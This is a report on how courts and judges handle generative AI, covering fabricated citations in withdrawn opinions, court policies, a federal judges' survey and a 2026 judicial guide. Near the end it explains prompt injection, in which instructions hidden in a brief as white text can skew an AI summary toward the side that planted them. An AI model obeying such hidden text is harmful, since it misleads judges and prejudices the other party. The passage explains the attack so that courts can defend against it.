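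Supervision is the most serious gap. Former federal judge Shira Scheindlin expects most judges would tell their clerks to check all AI results, according to the ABA Journal's *Who—or what—is to blame for 2 federal judges' error-filled withdrawn opinions?*. But judges can't supervise AI use they don't know about, and the intern in New Jersey hadn't disclosed it. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley argued that blaming staff doesn't excuse a judge, any more than blaming a paralegal excuses a lawyer. Dixon and colleagues would presumably agree, since they hold judges solely responsible for their decisions.

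Both judges changed their procedures. In Wingate's chambers, a second clerk now reviews every draft independently before the judge sees it, and staff print every cited case from Westlaw and attach it. Printing the cases would have exposed the *Cousins* citation, but not the invented plaintiffs or statutory phrases, which a clerk can find only by comparing the draft with the case file and the statute.

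Neals put in writing an existing oral ban on using AI for research and drafting, and added several levels of review. The review is probably the more useful change, because the intern had already broken the oral ban. Other judges and law professors thought courts had more to gain from embracing AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025).

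The Georgia divorce order that relied on fake case law points to another weakness. Part I requires verification "when AI or GenAI is used", but even if nobody in chambers has used AI, invented cases can reach an order through a lawyer's brief or a proposed order that a lawyer has drafted for the judge to sign. Checking every citation in every order is safer. A New York bill takes a similar approach and would prohibit judges from using fabricated legal authority in their rulings, according to the Post Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026).

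### Whether a judge has to decide

Checking a model's output, even perfectly, doesn't ensure that the judge makes the decision. A model could pick the winner and write the opinion, and a clerk could then confirm every citation in it. Dixon and colleagues rule out this arrangement on two grounds.

One claim in the Guidelines is that GenAI does not follow "the traditional reasoning process used by judicial officers" and does not exercise judgment or discretion. This claim is about what the technology can do, so it can go out of date. Models that work through intermediate steps before answering were already on sale when the Guidelines came out, and they have improved a great deal since. It is hard to test whether those steps amount to judicial reasoning, partly because nobody can observe a judge's reasoning directly either.

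Testing whether the answers are stable is easier. In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2025), James Grimmelmann, Ben Sobel and David Stein looked at experiments that used language models to interpret legal texts and found the results "brittle and arbitrary". That is a good reason not to rest a ruling on one chatbot's answer. Their draft dates from mid-2025, and newer models may do better. But they also argue that the usual justifications for using these models don't work in judging, and better models wouldn't necessarily resolve that objection.

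The other reason is that judicial authority belongs only to judges, however capable the tools become. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, similarly calls accuracy, transparency and accountability "easy" problems because one can at least imagine solving them. The "hard" problem is whether law that AI has written or substantially shaped can have the legitimacy of law made by people. Schlegel's answer, in the ABA Journal, is that the social contract calls for "a human being struggling through the difficulties of a case". According to Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026), Nathalie Smuha draws on a similar idea from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, whose ideal of judging requires certain human virtues as well as legal knowledge.

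Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, takes the opposite side and imagines a new democracy in 2030 where human legislators write the laws and a state-run model, Judge.AI, applies them. People could also ask the model for an advisory opinion in advance. Kieffaber addresses the argument to textualists, who hold that judges should follow the words of a law and not its supposed purpose. Kieffaber argues that if a model reads those words better than most judges do, textualists have to welcome it.

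This seriously challenges the second ground, because it suggests that judges have this authority only because current law gives it to them, and that a democracy could give it to something else. It doesn't justify an American judge letting a chatbot decide today, since no legislature has authorized that and the parties haven't agreed to it. A more modest proposal, in Lat's *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*, is that the parties could agree to have an AI judge rule first, with a right of appeal to a human.

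### Who writes the opinion

Even if the judge has to decide the case, someone else can write the opinion. Clerks have long drafted opinions for judges, and a judge who decides the result, supplies the reasons and checks the draft could treat a model's draft the same way. This may have real benefits. Re (2024) predicts in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions* that opinions will become cheaper to produce and that courts will provide them more widely and evenly. Some people who now get a ruling without reasons could then get an explanation of why they lost.

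Re also expects opinions to become less deliberative, which seems to be the strongest objection to AI drafting. Writing tests a decision, because a judge who can't make the reasons work on paper may realize that the result is wrong. A model can produce a fluent opinion for either side, so a fluent draft isn't evidence that the decision is sound. Schlegel's Phase 5 preserves the test only if the judge fills in the blank with worked-out reasons. According to Lee, Quebec's courts avoid the problem by letting judges use AI to revise, rephrase or translate only text they have written themselves, but this gives up most of the time AI drafting would save.

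AI drafting has become prominent enough that some people now defend it. On 4 December 2026, the law professor Lawrence Lessig published *Against AI-Shaming v2*, subtitled "Welcome Judges!", a post on the rise of AI-written judicial opinions.

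## How judges and courts responded

Two organizations republished the Guidelines, which is the clearest sign of direct uptake. EDRM reprinted the full text. The State Bar of Texas posted the original PDF on its practice website and also wrote an adaptation, *Responsible AI Use for Judges*, which breaks the principles into bullet points, keeps most of the wording and credits the original.

The 2025 text warns that GenAI tools "are not always trained on" authoritative legal sources. The Texas adaptation seems to have lost the words "not always", which a Texas judge would notice only by opening the PDF. The sentence now suggests that tools may be trained on such sources, which is closer to reassurance than to a warning.

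Republication shows that an organization found the text useful, but not that any judge follows it. Citations in court policies would be better evidence, but they are hard to count because many judges keep their chambers policies private. The authors also spread their ideas in ways that citations don't capture. According to the Texas Appellate Law Podcast, Schlegel has been setting up a Judicial AI Consortium with Rodriguez and the Colorado magistrate judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell, where judges can "ask stupid questions" and compare how they use AI.

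The interim federal guidance of July 2025 resembles the Guidelines, published five months earlier, but it is unclear whether the Guidelines influenced it. In a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), the federal courts' administrative agency, described the guidance as "general, non-technical suggestions". The Guidelines open by offering "general, non-technical advice". Both recommend checking all AI output and hold the user accountable for the result. The federal drafters may well have read the Guidelines, but the letter doesn't mention them, and West Virginia's ethics opinion had already told judges in 2023 to check AI's work and take responsibility for its mistakes.

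The District of Columbia's courts, where Dixon was a senior judge, set up a task force on AI before the Guidelines existed, in March 2024, according to the D.C. Bar's *Guardrails First*. Chief Judge Milton C. Lee Jr. of the Superior Court said that people coming to the courthouse were already using AI "quite a bit".

### Tools, delegation and disclosure in official policies

The Guidelines let the person using a tool decide whether it is safe enough, while official policies mostly give that decision to an institution. New York's court system issued an interim policy in October 2025 that requires training and limits judges and staff to products the court system has approved. Its Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts (2026) published an annual report in January with an appendix of ethical recommendations for judges and their staff. California's rule 10.430, which took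 effect in September 2025, required every state court that had not banned generative AI to adopt its own policy by 15 December. The federal guidance is looser, encouraging courts to consider defining the tasks for which people may use locally approved tools.

On delegation, the federal guidance is a little more specific than the Guidelines. It cautions against handing "core judicial functions" to AI, including deciding cases, and recommends extreme caution when AI helps with novel legal questions. That caution makes sense because a new question has few precedents for a tool to retrieve and leaves more to the judge's own judgment. Quebec's guidelines of September 2026 go further than the federal guidance and forbid delegating core judicial functions.

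California's binding rule requires policies that cover court staff in all their work, but cover judges only in tasks outside their role in deciding cases, such as writing emails and presentations. A separate standard covers that role, and it is only advisory, probably out of respect for judicial independence.

None of these American texts requires judges to tell the parties that AI helped with a ruling. The Guidelines leave the matter to local rules. Under the federal guidance, users should consider whom to tell and whether disclosure fits with their other duties, such as confidentiality. California's rule requires a notice when a court gives the public a work that consists entirely of AI output, so a few human edits would avoid the requirement.

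State Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced the New York bill against fabricated legal authority, according to the Post Journal. The bill would apply whether or not a judge had used AI, so the question of disclosure does not arise.

The public can't easily compare the federal guidance with any of these policies, because the federal courts have never released it. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary in England and Wales, by contrast, has published a statement of how its judges use AI, who oversees that use and what the safeguards are.

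Permanent federal rules are still some way off. Misuse of AI was among the main topics when leaders of the federal judiciary met in September 2026, according to Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight*. Sidney Thomas, the federal appeals judge who heads the judiciary's AI task force, reported on its progress afterwards. According to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters story, the 24-member task force has identified more than 60 issues and made 30 recommendations, including the interim guidance. Thomas expected more recommendations within a year, after which the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policymaking body, would consider them.

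The uses Thomas described were mostly clerical. In the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, people without lawyers filed 49% of the previous year's appeals. Their filings are often handwritten, and the court uses AI to convert them into readable text. The Ninth, Fifth and Sixth Circuits also use AI to check tens of thousands of filings against their formatting and procedural rules. Jeffrey Sutton, a Sixth Circuit judge, explained that the software flags defects but doesn't reject appeals, and the clerk's office asks the person to correct and refile the document. None of these uses involves deciding cases, though a misread word in a handwritten complaint could still change what the person alleged.

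### What federal judges reported

The figures on average use come from a random survey of federal judges, reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) divided a list of 1,738 active judges into bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges and drew about 29% of each group at random, 502 in all. They emailed a five-minute questionnaire on 2 December 2025, closed it on 19 December and received 112 replies, a response rate of 22.3%.

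The figure of more than 60% counts every judge who had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools at work, however rarely; 22.4% did so weekly or daily. But when asked later what they used AI for, 51% said they didn't use it in their work. Fifteen of those judges had just reported using one of the tools, including three who used one every week. Depending on the question, the share of users was between about a half and three-fifths.

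Legal research was the most common use, at 30.0%, followed by reviewing documents at 15.5%. Only 1.8% (two of 110 judges) used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions. Two judges selected "make decisions", which on its face is the one task that both the Guidelines and the federal guidance reserve for judges. They were not asked what kind of decisions they meant.

Judges used AI built into legal research services more than general chatbots. Westlaw's AI research tools were the most widely used, at 38.4%, ahead of ChatGPT at 28.6%. This fits the guidelines' advice to use tools with reputable legal sources, but Jaitley and colleagues suggest that judges may simply trust vendors they already know.

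About a third of the judges permitted or encouraged AI in chambers, 17.6% discouraged it without a formal ban, 20.4% formally prohibited it, and 24.1% had no official policy. On training, 45.5% said that court administrators had provided none, and 15.7% weren't sure. About three in four judges who knew of an offer attended, which suggests that judges are interested but too little training is available.

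| | Bankruptcy judges | Magistrate judges | District judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 31 | 32 | 43 |
| Never used a listed AI tool at work | 36% | 38% | 47% |
| Permit or encourage AI in chambers | 30% | 40% | 33% |
| Formally prohibit it | 7% | 27% | 26% |
| Have no official policy | 33% | 23% | 14% |
| Attended AI training from the courts | 37% | 40% | 17% |

Each group had so few replies that only the larger differences are worth considering. Six appeals judges also replied, too few to support conclusions about appeals courts.

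The policy labels are also less informative than the judges' comments, because two chambers with opposite labels might differ little in practice. One judge who "formally prohibited" AI let clerks use it for legal research on Westlaw. Another who "permitted and encouraged" it had a firm rule against using it to write orders, opinions or communications.

Several comments support the Guidelines' emphasis on checking AI output. One judge's clerk wrote a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for a memo on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases it cited were fake. Another judge had heard from a colleague about an AI summary of a transcript that included a witness who never testified. Summarizing is one of the uses on the 2025 list.

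Some judges feared that clerks would lose the ability to research and write, a problem that the Guidelines hardly address. As one put it, "The undergraduate students of 2025 are the law clerks of 2030". Dixon and colleagues warn that overreliance undermines human judgment, but they don't discuss how a new clerk would develop that judgment if AI does the early work. Checking AI output requires the same skills, so losing them would also weaken the main safeguard.

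Judges also worried about people without lawyers using AI to produce long filings that look sophisticated but are often frivolous. Law360 reported that nearly all of the thirteen early adopters whom the National Center for State Courts helped to interview were concerned about such filings, or about privacy and invented cases. The Guidelines mention people without lawyers only as a group that AI can help.

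Some judges also complained that they had few approved tools. One called the judiciary's approved tools "basically nil", and another was waiting for the results of a pilot program before getting access. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Martin, 2026) calls judges' options unsatisfactory and proposes a secure system, controlled by the judiciary, in which they could test the most advanced models. This would address a weakness in both approaches to approval. Judges who must assess a vendor's terms themselves may misjudge them, and judges who must wait for an approved list may have nothing to use or may turn to a public chatbot.

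### How far to trust the survey

Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of 9 percentage points either way for a question that splits the judges evenly. That margin accounts only for chance in which judges were sampled, and the 390 judges who received the survey but didn't answer may differ from those who did. If none of the 390 had ever used AI at work, about 14% of all 502 judges would be users, and if all of them had, about 91% would be. Neither extreme is likely, but the true figure could easily lie outside the margin.

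Judges also may not know what their clerks do, and some admitted they don't. The results leave out state judges, who make up the majority of American judges. The results are a year old, which is a long time for this technology, and regular use has probably risen since.

Rodriguez co-wrote both the survey report and the Guidelines, which were published in the same journal, and Grossman sat on the New York City Bar Association subcommittee that collaborated on the survey. Only Northwestern University researchers saw the raw responses, which protects the data but not necessarily the choice of questions or how the answers were interpreted. The results don't look like advocacy because they are mixed. For example, judges split almost evenly between optimism and concern.

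The survey can't show whether the Guidelines changed anything, because it had no questions about them and there was no matching survey from before February 2025. None of the comments that Jaitley and colleagues published mentions the Guidelines, although some refer to the federal task force or to court policy. The withdrawn rulings of July 2025 had a clearer effect. One judge wrote that such incidents prevented them from "exploring AI further at this time".

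### The 2026 Guide

In August 2026, five of the six authors published a longer guide, *The Judicious Judge's Guide to Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (the 2026 Guide), with six sections and two appendices. According to eDiscovery Today, it is based on the Model Code of Judicial Conduct. The 2025 text referred only in general terms to the applicable canons of conduct. Using the Model Code lets judges connect the advice to duties that their own states may enforce, although the 2026 Guide itself is still voluntary.

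The largest change is a section on high-risk and generally inappropriate uses, which the Guidelines lacked. It covers:

- using AI to research parties, witnesses or other facts outside the record
- relying on opaque risk scores for bail, sentencing and similar decisions
- delegating substantive reasoning, such as weighing evidence or deciding whether a witness is credible
- putting sealed or sensitive material into consumer AI systems without adequate protection
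- deploying AI agents without consulting the court's IT and security staff

The advice on risk scores has changed from "great caution" to avoiding opaque tools altogether. The item on reasoning brings the advice closer to Quebec's position, though drafting routine orders and editing a judge's writing remain among the promising uses.

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks in several steps, such as opening files, searching databases and sending messages, with little human direction. Unlike a chatbot, an agent can act on its own mistakes without waiting for a person to do so. Wingate's chambers put an unreviewed draft on the docket, and an agent with access to the filing system could do the same with no person involved. IT staff therefore need to decide first what an agent can access.

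The 2026 Guide also recommends written chambers policies, which nearly a quarter of the surveyed judges lacked. A policy should state which uses are permitted or prohibited, list the approved tools, and set rules for handling data and disclosing AI use. The Guide also gives advice on vendor contracts, staff training and checklists.

The advice on research tools has also improved. "Navigating AI in the Judiciary" set a condition about training in 2025, but its authors now favor a "mosaic architecture", which makes the model write from primary sources that the tool has retrieved.

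Appendix A lists 19 uses, up from 14. For each use, not just legal research, it gives the usual type of tool and the main safeguards. The new list includes converting handwriting to text, which one judge in the survey said would be "amazing" for filings by people without lawyers.

Another section deals with AI problems that arise in litigation, including deepfakes (convincing fake recordings or images), invented citations and prompt injection. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions for an AI tool in a document, for example in white text on a white page. If a judge asks a tool to summarize a brief with such text, the summary may favor the side that wrote it, and a clerk who reads only the visible brief could have trouble working out why.

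eDiscovery Today recommended the 2026 Guide to everyone in the legal system, but warned that Appendix B, a collection of existing court guidance, would soon be out of date. Law360 Pulse's *How Judges Can Face 'Fear Of The Unknown' In Using AI* describes its aim as demystifying the technology and showing judges and their staff how to use it in handling cases.

Goddard and Thumma, who co-wrote the guidelines, gave their views of the judges' response at a conference in the fall of 2026. Everlaw, which sells AI software to litigators, hosted the event, so the setting favored enthusiasm. Pemberton (2026), in *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology*, reports that Goddard saw "a really welcome change", with many more judges interested in learning to use AI. Thumma said that "a tide is rising" of curious colleagues, but that some judges still wish generative AI didn't exist.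 Willie J. Epps Jr., a federal judge in Missouri who did not work on either text, described a more defensive response. He now examines filings "with a critical eye, even from the top law firms", and reviews clerks' drafts more strictly because the clerks use AI.

Thumma had recently retired from the bench and now directs the Arizona Supreme Court's Center for Forensics and Artificial Intelligence. Arizona has sent a survey to its trial and appeals judges to find out how they use AI and what guidance they still need, and Thumma hopes other states will do the same.
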